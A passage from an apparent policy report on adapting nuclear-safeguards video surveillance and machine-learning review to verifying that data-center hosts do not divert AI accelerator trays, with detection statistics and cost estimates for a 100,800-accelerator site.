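Scene-change detection, the oldest method, counts the pixels that differ between two pictures, so it flags people and lamps as readily as nuclear material. Inspectors reduce the number of flagged events by drawing areas of interest, such as the edge of a cooling pool, and ignoring changes elsewhere. According to *VideoZoom*, a web page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, fewer than one surveillance picture in 10,000 is relevant to safeguards, which is at most about one per camera per week at one picture a minute.

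Areas of interest work well for routine operations because inspectors know where those take place, but someone stealing material can do it elsewhere in the picture. In a data hall, an area drawn around the fronts of the racks would not cover a technician lowering a GPU module through a gap in the floor.

The VideoZoom software looks for changes across the whole picture. It detects too many changes to view one by one, so it condenses them into four layers of chronological summaries. A reviewer dismisses most changes at a glance and zooms in on the rest until the original images play. This makes review faster, but a person still has to reject the irrelevant changes.

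### Object detection

An object detector finds only particular kinds of objects, such as fuel casks. Most detectors in the safeguards experiments are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small filters. The early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the last ones identify the object. To train the network, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and label each object. The training program then adjusts the filters until the network produces similar boxes.

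Inspectorates rarely have thousands of labeled pictures, so researchers use transfer learning. They start with a network that others have trained on pictures of everyday objects such as cars and dogs. This network already recognizes edges and surfaces, so they retrain only its later layers on their own pictures.

Cui and colleagues tested automated detection in 2018 with about 650 pictures of drums and other containers. They took some of the pictures outside the test buildings because a real plant might not allow photographs of its equipment in place. In a waste-packing hall at Brookhaven National Laboratory, their detector had a mean average precision of 80.66 percent. They also tested a detector for a simulated fuel pool, but they used the same pictures they had trained it on, so that test shows only that the program runs.

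In *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) described a later, larger test that used 2,384 pictures of used-fuel casks from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities. They trained the detector on roughly 1,900 pictures, tested it on 475 others chosen at random, and reported a mean average precision of 92.9 percent. Detectors trained on fewer pictures performed almost as well.

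Mean average precision combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of correct boxes, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of objects the detector missed. Each box has a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score a box needs to count. If the test pictures contain 100 casks, a strict setting might produce 60 boxes, 59 of them correct, for a precision of 98 percent and a recall of 59 percent. A looser setting might produce 110 boxes, 95 of them correct, which lowers precision to 86 percent and raises recall to 95 percent. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall at every setting. If the detector looks for several types of object, the final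 score is the mean of their average precisions.

A score of 92.9 percent measures how well the detector finds casks in single pictures, averaged over many settings. It is not the share of diversions the detector would catch, because an inspectorate would choose one setting and need to detect whole events. Detecting an event can be easier than finding a cask in a single picture. A camera taking a picture a minute might photograph the same cask 1,000 times in a day, and the detector needs to recognize it in only a few of them. But if a crane hides the cask, the detector may miss it in every picture.

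The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, and presumably from the same cameras, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work at a sixth facility. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. Current software would very likely score higher, but it would still need a separate test against people trying to hide a cask.

Inspectors also need to know what happens to an object, because a cask's movement into or out of a pool matters more than its presence beside one. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) report early success with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one picture to the next. It could indicate when a cask entered or left a pool. They also proposed running the software as footage arrived at the IAEA's headquarters, so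 that inspectors would not have to wait for it when they began a review.

By 2024 the IAEA had built a similar system for the CANDU reactors whose cask movements take so long to review. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) describe servers that analyze footage as it arrives, then mark cask movements in the agency's review software. The system can also fill in part of the inspector's report with a list of expected activities. The researchers found it far more accurate than motion detection, which is easy to outperform in a busy reactor hall. An inspectorate would also want to know how many cask movements the system missed.

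### Learning what is normal

An object detector finds only the kinds of objects it was trained to find. An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern from ordinary, unlabeled footage and flags whatever departs from it. In the version Gastelum and colleagues tested, a neural network predicts the next image from the previous ones. The software subtracts the prediction from the actual image to get an error score for each pixel. It can then add up the scores or count the pixels that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real anomalies but produces more false alarms.

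Gastelum and colleagues tested the method on several days of scripted container movements, filmed by two of the IAEA's newer cameras. The scores rose while a container went into a pool, but part of the rise came from ripples in the water and a group of people gathered to watch. The first picture also scored high, because the network had no earlier pictures to base a prediction on. The researchers acknowledge that events the network scores as unusual may not matter for safeguards.

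This method could help detect events at unusual times or places in a data hall, such as a loaded cart heading for a door that nobody uses. It would be much worse at detecting a tray swap disguised as a repair, because the swap would look like the genuine repairs in the network's training footage. A host could also steal trays while the network was still being trained, and the network would then classify such thefts as normal.

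A high accuracy rate can be misleading when most recorded activity is normal. If 990 of 1,000 recorded activities are normal, a program that labels all of them normal is 99 percent accurate but detects none of the other 10. *Field Test of a Machine Learning Technique for Safeguards Assessment* (Branney, Muhammad and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial that took account of this problem. The researchers simulated a plant with more than 50 sensors, added artificial signs of misuse and diversion, and checked how well several programs recognized both those cases and the normal ones. The accuracy rates were above 99 percent.

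But the researchers had also written the rules that defined a diversion, mostly by adding up the sensor signals and comparing the total with a threshold. The programs had to recover a known rule, which is much easier than detecting a scheme that a government has designed to look normal.

Branney and colleagues then moved to a real fuel plant in the United States to learn from camera footage how uranium cylinders usually move. In 2021 they were still training the software to recognize the cylinders. They warned that learning a plant's routine would take a lot of footage, and that operators' worries about cameras could delay or stop such a project.

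### Searching with words

Multimodal models work with both pictures and text. Some of them turn a picture or a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Training on pictures with captions gives matching pictures and sentences similar embeddings. If **u** is the embedding of a reviewer's query and **v** that of a picture, the software can measure how well they match with

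similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A reviewer could type "a person pulling a tray out of a rack" and look at the best matches first, without anyone having labeled any trays. However, the software always returns best matches, even if nobody touched a rack. To use it as an alarm, inspectors would have to choose a minimum similarity and test how many removals fall below it.

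In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) describe review tools of this kind that they built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They used the tools at a training exercise that produced footage similar to what the IAEA collects. The tools processed the images overnight, and the team showed participants the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with text. The demonstration shows that the method can deliver results within a day, but the participants' approval doesn't show how many events the tools miss.

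Other multimodal models answer questions about a picture in sentences, which is convenient but adds another kind of error, since such a model might describe a closed slot as open. The experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI considered plausible but false answers a persistent feature of language models. They still recommended trying multimodal models on unexpected movements in surveillance footage, because they can give useful results with few labeled examples, but noted that smaller programs built for one task are often more reliable. Multimodal models have improved a lot since that workshop, so an inspectorate should compare current ones with a small dedicated detector on its own footage before choosing.

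### The European tool that cut 700 events to 11

The best evidence that automated analysis saves time in practice comes from the European Union, where Euratom inspectors review surveillance footage in Luxembourg. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool can reduce the number of events they have to review closely from 700 to 11 over six months. Euratom is introducing it at nuclear sites across the EU.

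The tool, Next Generation Model Trainer, lets inspectors train the software themselves. This is necessary because facilities differ so much that each task needs its own training, and the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside labeling company. Inspectors therefore have to label the pictures, and they have little time for it (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer et al., 2023, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*).

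The tool reduces this work by giving each camera and area of interest its own small model (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*). A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into a set of features. The much smaller model then uses these features to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a cask is present. The tool uses active learning, which selects the pictures whose labels would improve the model most, often those with the least certain predictions, for a person to label. It also uses label propagation, which extends a label from one picture to similar ones.

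Reviewing 700 events at 30 seconds each takes almost six hours, while reviewing 11 takes less than six minutes. The saving is worthwhile only if the 689 discarded events were irrelevant. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds "everything that matters", but its announcement doesn't include a rate of missed events or explain how they were looked for. The announcement describes a long period of testing with inspectors, and the 2026 paper reports a validation campaign at the inspectorates.

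To measure how often the software misses relevant events, someone has to review the discarded events too, or compare the software's results with a complete list of what happened. Even if all 11 events remaining from those six months were relevant and a full review found no others, inspectors could be 95 percent confident only that the software misses fewer than about 24 percent of such events. Combining results from many sites could reduce that uncertainty.

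Newer results may come from the IAEA's safeguards symposium in November 2026. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* (2026) listed the use of AI and the oversight of AI tools among its topics. Xinhua's account of the symposium's opening mentions progress on inspectors' equipment but gives no figures for automated review.

### From casks to trays

Unlike a used-fuel cask, which is large, slow-moving and visually distinct from most things around it, a compute tray is small, looks like its neighbors and can leave its slot within minutes. Repairs would also make tray movements routine.

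Tray replacements would still be rare in the footage. At the site with 25,200 trays, the 140 cameras facing the fronts of the racks would take about 6 million pictures a month if each took one a minute. If each of the month's 252 replacements appeared in four pictures, about 1,000 pictures would show a tray being replaced, or one in 6,000, which is close to the share of relevant pictures at nuclear plants. In the aisle where technicians make 40 visits a day and replace one tray, a filter as selective as the European tool would leave one or two events a day to review.

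Data halls also have an advantage over reactor halls because their racks stand in identical rows and do not move. Inspectors could mark the position of each slot once, and the software would then only have to check whether each slot held its tray. One camera could cover ten racks, or 180 compute-tray slots. Checking fixed slots is more like the yes-or-no decisions of the European tool than a search for casks anywhere in a hall.

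Training a separate model for every camera would be harder. With 252 replacements a month spread over 140 cameras, each camera would record fewer than two on average, leaving its model almost no examples to learn from. If all the cameras with the same view shared a single model, they would supply it with about 1,000 pictures of replacements a month, and within two months it would have as many as the 2021 cask detector. The inspectorate would have to repeat some of this work for each new rack design.

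The software should output a list of tray movements, with the rack, slot and time of each. A second program could compare this list with the host's work orders and send reviewers only those movements and work orders that have no match. Reviewers would then spend little time on honest work, except when a whole hall is being upgraded.

False alarms are manageable if the software uses more than one picture. A detector that wrongly reported a missing tray in one picture out of 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms per camera each week. Requiring the tray to appear missing in two pictures in a row would remove most of them if the errors were random. It would not prevent a false alarm caused by a cart that looked like an open tray and stood in the aisle for an hour. The software would also miss any swap that was over before the second picture.

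Automated analysis would not reveal a replica that a technician installed under a valid work order, so inspectors would still have to test the replacement trays.

### Too few examples of cheating

Nobody has a collection of footage of states stealing accelerators, and nuclear inspectorates have few real diversions to learn from. Researchers partly solve this by making artificial examples. Wolfart and colleagues combined a neural network pretrained on other images with computer-generated images and a small number of real ones, and got promising results in a laboratory. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes Sandia's Limbo collection, which includes artificial images of uranium hexafluoride containers for the same purpose.

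Manufacturers' drawings would make it easy to generate pictures of trays half out of their slots, with different lighting and with technicians in different positions. Training on these pictures helps the software recognize trays, but it helps less with detecting a method of theft the programmers have not thought of.

Software can also learn from simulated routes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted to use radiation sensors at six places to recognize trucks carrying irradiated material between a reactor and a processing plant, but there had been too few real transfers to train a neural network. Dayman, Hite and colleagues therefore simulated trucks taking random routes at different speeds, along with the sensors' likely errors (*Tracking Material Transfers at a Nuclear Facility with Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, 2021). They labeled the known transfer routes and trained the network to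 tell them from the rest.

The researchers then applied the network to a month of real data, divided into more than 2,200 periods of 20 minutes. The network raised four alarms. One matched a known transfer, and the researchers had not yet found the causes of the other three. Four alarms are easy to investigate, but one confirmed transfer is too few to estimate how many transfers the network would miss.

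An inspectorate could use the same idea to follow hardware through a data center. It would simulate carts traveling from a rack to the repair bench, the storeroom or the loading dock, and train the software on the order in which they should appear on the cameras. The software would then flag a cart that passed the camera outside the hall but never reached the bench, even if no single image looked suspicious.

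Because data centers differ, an inspectorate should also test a model at sites that were not used to train it. For example, it could train the model on footage from four data centers, test it on a fifth, and repeat this until each has been the test site. The lowest of the five scores would be a better guide to a new site than the average, since a host could choose to cheat wherever the model worked worst. A host might also try to deceive the model, so the inspectorate should keep the trained model secret and have people check some of the footage that the model does not flag.

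### What people should still review

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. For data centers, the strongest reason for human review is that software repeats its mistakes. If a model fails to notice trays leaving the bottom slot of a rack, it will miss them on every camera that uses it, and a host that discovers this can repeatedly remove trays from the bottom slots. Two human reviewers are less likely to miss exactly the same things.

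An inspectorate could provide this check by having people review a random sample of the discarded events each month, rather than all of them. If the software has wrongly discarded 20 tray removals among 689 events, a sample of 100 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has wrongly discarded only one, the chance is about 15 percent. Random checks would therefore probably reveal a faulty model but miss a single theft.

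Software may also make human reviewers better at spotting suspicious events. In visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Once software has removed clips of legitimate repairs and empty aisles, a larger share of the remaining clips will show something that needs an explanation. However, reviewers may come to trust the software and stop looking carefully at events it has rated as unlikely. Hiding the rating until the reviewer has decided would reduce that risk.

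When software filters footage for human reviewers, an event is detected only if both notice it. If the software flags 90 percent of the tray removals that a camera shows clearly, and reviewers recognize 70 percent of those flagged, together they catch 63 percent. For a 30 percent chance of catching a removal, the cameras would then have to show about 48 percent of removals clearly, compared with 43 percent if the software missed none. A fairly good filter therefore reduces detection only slightly and saves most of the review time.

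### Testing with staged removals

The most direct way to measure these rates is to remove trays on purpose and see who notices. Inspectors, or technicians working under their direction, would take trays out of their slots in a working hall while the cameras and software ran as usual. The reviewers would not know which removals were tests. If the software finds all *n* of them, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is

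1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Staged removals, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 140 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

A few misses raise these limits noticeably. If the software misses 3 of 60 removals, its true miss rate could be as high as 12 percent.

Testing the software on easy cases takes much less work with genuine repairs, because the work orders list when and where trays moved. If the software finds all 252 replacements in a month, it probably misses fewer than about 1.2 percent of ordinary ones. Any listed replacement it doesn't find needs investigating anyway, because either the software missed it or the work order was false.

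Staged removals should therefore concentrate on the methods a thief would use. The crew could swap a tray as fast as possible, stand between the camera and the slot, work at the end of a row where the picture is least detailed, or hide the removal among real repairs during an upgrade. The inspectorate should report results for each method separately. If the software finds all 30 removals in plain view but misses 12 of 30 that a technician's body partly hides, the overall miss rate is 20 percent, but the rate is 40 percent for the partly hidden removals, the method a host would choose.

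The tests should also cover every camera, because one badly aimed camera hardly affects the average. Staging one four-minute swap in front of each of 140 cameras would take a crew just over nine hours, plus the time to shut down the trays. Inspectors could do some of these swaps during the first count, when they are already opening trays.

The host will know about any staged removal that its own staff help with, so inspectors should not tell it which ones the software detected. Otherwise, the host would learn from the tests how to avoid detection. Inspectors also need to keep the test footage out of the training data, because a model can memorize its training images. They could then run the same footage through each new version of the software to check that an update had not made detection worse. A new rack design would require new staged removals.

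Some tests should continue through human review to the decision to send inspectors to the rack, so that the inspectorate can measure the whole process directly instead of multiplying separate estimates. If software and reviewers together caught 15 of 30 staged removals, the inspectorate could be 95 percent confident of catching at least about a third of such removals, enough to meet the 30 percent standard for a single tray. The tests should also measure how long the decision takes. If footage waited two weeks for review, the inspectorate would miss the nine-day limit for eight trays even if the reviewer spotted every removal.

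## A worked example with 100,800 accelerators

This example again uses the site with 1,400 Vera Rubin racks. Each rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, so the site holds 25,200 trays and 100,800 accelerators. Supermicro (2025) lists the same layout for the earlier GB200 rack. Some inputs for sizing the site's surveillance come from published sources, and others are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
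|---|---|---|
| Racks on the site | 1,400 | Assumed |
| Trays per rack, accelerators per tray | 18 and 4 | Sourced |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 4 | Assumed |
| Racks per camera | 10, front and back | Calculated from an assumed camera |
| Picture interval | 10 seconds | Assumed, within the IAEA's range |
| Viewing speed | 10 pictures a second | Assumed |
| Accelerator failures | 9% a year | Sourced, from 2024 |
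| Trays pulled per failure | 1 | Assumed, as an upper bound |
| Review of one repair | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Alarms per relevant event | 64 | Sourced, from nuclear sites |
| Review of one alarm | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Opening and testing a tray | 30 minutes for two people | Assumed |
| Cost of one staff member | €191,000 a year | Sourced, from the IAEA's 2023 budget |
| Cost of one installed camera | €20,000–50,000 | Assumed |
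| Value of one rack | $4 million | MIRI's assumption |

The results describe an ordinary day, not a week in which crews are replacing a whole hall.

### 2.4 million pictures a day

The site would need 280 cameras if one camera covered the front of every ten racks and another covered the back. Five such sites would need about as many cameras as the IAEA Bulletin reports at nuclear facilities worldwide. The IAEA's current camera would cover only six or seven racks, so one site would need 400 to 470 of them.

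At one picture every ten seconds, 280 cameras take about 2.4 million pictures a day. A person viewing ten pictures a second would need 67 hours to get through one day's pictures, so the inspectorate would have to employ about 15 full-time viewers. A four-minute tray replacement would be on screen for 2.4 seconds. Taking one picture a minute would cut the viewing time to 11 hours, but the replacement would be on screen for less than half a second.

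Sending the pictures out of the building is easier. If each picture is 1 megabyte, which is another guess, the site would transmit about 224 megabits per second, which one ordinary fiber link can easily carry.

### How many repairs to expect

Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on about 16,000 GPUs. Glenn K. Lockwood lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory during the 54-day run. With the full cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the yearly failure rate is

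(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9 percent

At that rate, 100,800 accelerators would have about 25 failures a day. If technicians pulled a tray for each one and a reviewer took five minutes to compare the pictures with the work order, reviewing repairs would take about two hours a day.

A newer paper from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the site would have 29 interruptions a day at that rate, 23 of them from hardware. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about a third of the interruptions in Meta's job, which would be nine a day at the site. But the paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. The two figures don't agree, so an inspectorate should treat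 them as a range.

One tray per accelerator failure is an upper bound because restarting the software often solves the problem. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, explains that an error in a GPU's memory can stop a program but leave the GPU able to run the next one. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where it fixed 73 percent. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster that runs models for users, and says that failures requiring a GPU reset were rare.

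*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports the lowest replacement rate, from 128 second-hand GPUs of an older type. Of 58 incidents in a year, eight required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. At that rate, the site with 100,800 accelerators would replace about two GPUs a day, though a rate based on one failure is very uncertain.

Other sources suggest higher figures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If trays failed at that rate, technicians would pull 17 to 42 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days, which scales to 62 failures a day for 100,800 accelerators.

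A new site could have many more failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers dealt with recurring faults. If those percentages refer to servers, and trays fail at the same rate as servers, the site would start with about 500 failures a day and eventually have about 25. The inspectorate would face its heaviest workload while its reviewers were still learning.

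None of these rates comes from Vera Rubin hardware. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe its compute tray as cableless, which may remove one source of faults. But *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the previous generation, possibly because they have more memory.

Twenty-five tray pulls a day is a reasonable planning figure, but the true number could be a tenth of that or three times as many. The examples so far used a rate about a third as high, 1 percent of trays a month.

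### False alarms and filtering

In the Joint Research Centre's example, inspectors had to look closely at 11 of 700 events, or about one in 64. If relevant events are as rare among the alarms in a data hall, 25 repairs a day would be spread among about 1,600 alarms. At one minute per alarm, finding the repairs would take reviewers a total of about 27 working hours each day.

If a filter passed only the 25 repairs, staff would still spend two hours a day comparing them with work orders. Checking a random 5 percent of the discarded alarms would add 1.3 hours. The filter would therefore save about 25 hours a day, the work of nearly six full-time employees, or €1.1 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per person.

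The ratio of 64 to one is a weak basis for planning because most of the alarms would come from people walking past the racks, whether or not a tray had failed. If technicians made 40 visits a day to the racks in front of each of the 140 front cameras, they would trigger 5,600 alarms, which would take 93 hours to review, even on a day without repairs. More reliable accelerators would reduce the time spent on work orders, but a filter would still be needed.

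### One false repair a day

Suppose the host falsifies one repair a day, either by installing a replica or by removing a working tray as "broken". In a year the host would collect 365 trays with 1,460 accelerators, equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The host could equip one data center of that size with the accelerators from a year of false repairs.

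Thirty false repairs a month would barely stand out in a count of all repairs, even if inspectors knew the rate of genuine repairs exactly. At 25 genuine repairs a day, the monthly total would be about 750 and would typically vary by about 27 through chance. The false repairs would be much easier to notice if only two trays a day failed, because they would raise the monthly total from about 65 to 95. But published rates range from two to 80 a day, so a host that cheated from the beginning could make its inflated rate look normal.

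Opening trays is a better test. Each repair involves two trays, the one removed and the one installed, so 25 repairs involve 50 trays. In a false repair, at least one of the two is not what the host says it is. If inspectors open a random 5 percent of the trays and recognize every false one, the probability that they miss all *k* false repairs is 0.95^*k*. That probability drops below 5 percent at the 59th false repair, by which time 236 accelerators have been removed.

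| Share of trays opened | Trays opened a day | False repairs before a 95% chance of catching one | Accelerators gone | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 59 | 236 | 944 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 56 | 224 |
| 30% | 15 | 9 | 36 | 144 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 20 | 80 |

These losses don't depend on how many false repairs the host carries out each day. At five a day, it would reach the 59th in 12 days instead of 59, and the loss would still be 236 accelerators.

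Opening 20 percent of the trays instead of 5 percent cuts the loss by three-quarters and requires inspectors to open 7.5 more trays a day. Going from 20 to 50 percent saves only another 36 accelerators and requires them to open 15 more trays a day. The example goal is a 30 percent chance of catching the loss of one tray and a 90 percent chance of catching the loss of eight. Opening 20 percent would fall short because the chance for eight would be 83 percent. Opening 30 percent would meet both standards, provided that inspectors opened the trays within a few days of each repair. Even at 50 percent, the host could gather five times the draft treaty's limit on undeclared chips before its chance of getting caught reached 95 percent.

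Reading the electronic identity of every replacement tray would take a team less than an hour a day and should catch most replicas. Inspectors could then spend most of their time opening the removed trays.

The host could take more accelerators from its spares than through false repairs. Companies may need to buy 10 to 20 percent extra hardware as a buffer against failures, according to Prabhudev and Ketkar in *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*. For this site, that would be 2,520 to 5,040 more trays. If the host kept 2,520 spare trays in a storeroom, they would contain as many accelerators as the host could take in almost seven years of daily false repairs. A few cameras and a seal on the storeroom door would be among the best purchases the inspectorate could make.

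### Which inputs matter most

The first row of the next table is a base case with 25 repairs a day, filtered alarms with a 5 percent spot check, and 30 percent of handled trays opened. Each other row changes one input. The number of false alarms stays the same when repairs change, because technicians still walk the aisles.

| Case | Staff hours a day | Accelerators gone before a 95% chance of catching a false repair |
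|---|---|---|
| Base case | 18 | 36 |
| 2 repairs a day | 3 | 36 |
| 80 repairs a day | 56 | 36 |
| No filter | 44 | 36 |
| Ten minutes to review a repair | 20 | 36 |
| One picture a minute | 18 | 36 |
| 5% of trays opened | 6 | 236 |
| 50% of trays opened | 28 | 20 |
| Inspectors recognize only half the fakes | 18 | 76 |

The repair rate has the largest effect on the workload, mostly because inspectors have to open 30 percent of whatever technicians handle. It is also the least certain input, so the parties should ask the host for its maintenance records before deciding how many inspectors to send. The filter has the second-largest effect on the workload.

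The number of accelerators the host can take through false repairs depends only on the share of trays opened and the inspectors' skill at recognizing fakes. The picture interval matters only for swaps the host doesn't report.

### What it would cost

Nobody seems to have published the price of a safeguards camera. Stotles' *Framework supply contract regarding the supply of NGSS equipment, software and service* shows that Euratom awarded a €4 million contract for the IAEA's type of camera system, but gives no quantity. The 55,600 items in the IAEA's equipment register cost over €259 million, or about €4,700 each on average. If the agency had spent all of that on its 1,400 or so cameras, each would have cost €185,000, which gives a rough ceiling. The assumed €20,000 to €50,000 per camera, including cables and a share of the recorders, lies between that average and the ceiling.

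The site would need its 280 hall cameras and perhaps 40 more for doors, repair benches and storerooms. These 320 cameras would cost €6.4 million to €16 million at the assumed prices, or €59 million at the ceiling price.

Staff would probably cost more than cameras over the life of the system. Two inspectors on duty around the clock would provide 48 working hours a day, enough for the 18 hours of work in the base case, the loading dock, and recounts after camera failures, but not for 80 repairs a day. Filling those two posts would take 11 people working 1,600 hours a year each. With four more for analysis, maintenance and management, the team would cost about €2.9 million a year.

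A second method gives a much higher figure. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Dividing that year's safeguards budget of €162 million by those days gives about €11,300 per day. Two inspectors on each of three shifts would spend 2,190 days a year at the site, which would cost about €25 million. This figure is probably too high for a data center, because the IAEA's budget also pays for laboratories, satellite images and the evaluation of whole countries.

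Neither method captures everything. Governments pay for some expensive equipment and training through voluntary contributions, which came to €20.1 million in 2019 on top of regular spending of €142.9 million (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation*). The regular spending averaged about €108,000 for each of the 1,324 facilities and other reporting areas it covered. Even the lower staff estimate for the data center is 27 times that average.

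The cost is still small compared with the value of the hardware. At MIRI's assumed $4 million per rack, the racks are worth $5.6 billion, more than ten times the regular operating budget of €436.1 million in the IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*. Five years of surveillance and inspection would cost €21 million to €140 million, or 0.4 to 2.5 percent of the racks' value if euros and dollars are treated as equal. The first count would add about half a million euros if ten teams took electronic readings and also opened trays.

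Other verification equipment could cost as much as the cameras. MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters and jammers to block secret communication would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or $6 million to $26 million for the site. MIRI also suggests taking a few racks apart completely to look for hidden components. Taking apart ten racks would use up tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time, which could exceed the lower estimate for five years of cameras and inspectors.

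The host would lose little computing time to the inspections. Opening 30 percent of the trays handled would switch off seven or eight working trays a day, out of 25,200, for half an hour each. The parties would still have to agree on who pays for the inspections, which can take a long time. In August 2025 the IAEA was still discussing the costs and funding of new monitoring equipment for some of Canada's reactors, years after the project began.

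With one false repair a day, the host would gain accelerators worth about $44 million a year, at $30,000 each. The whole surveillance system would cost about €28 million a year on the higher estimate, with the cost of the cameras spread over five years.
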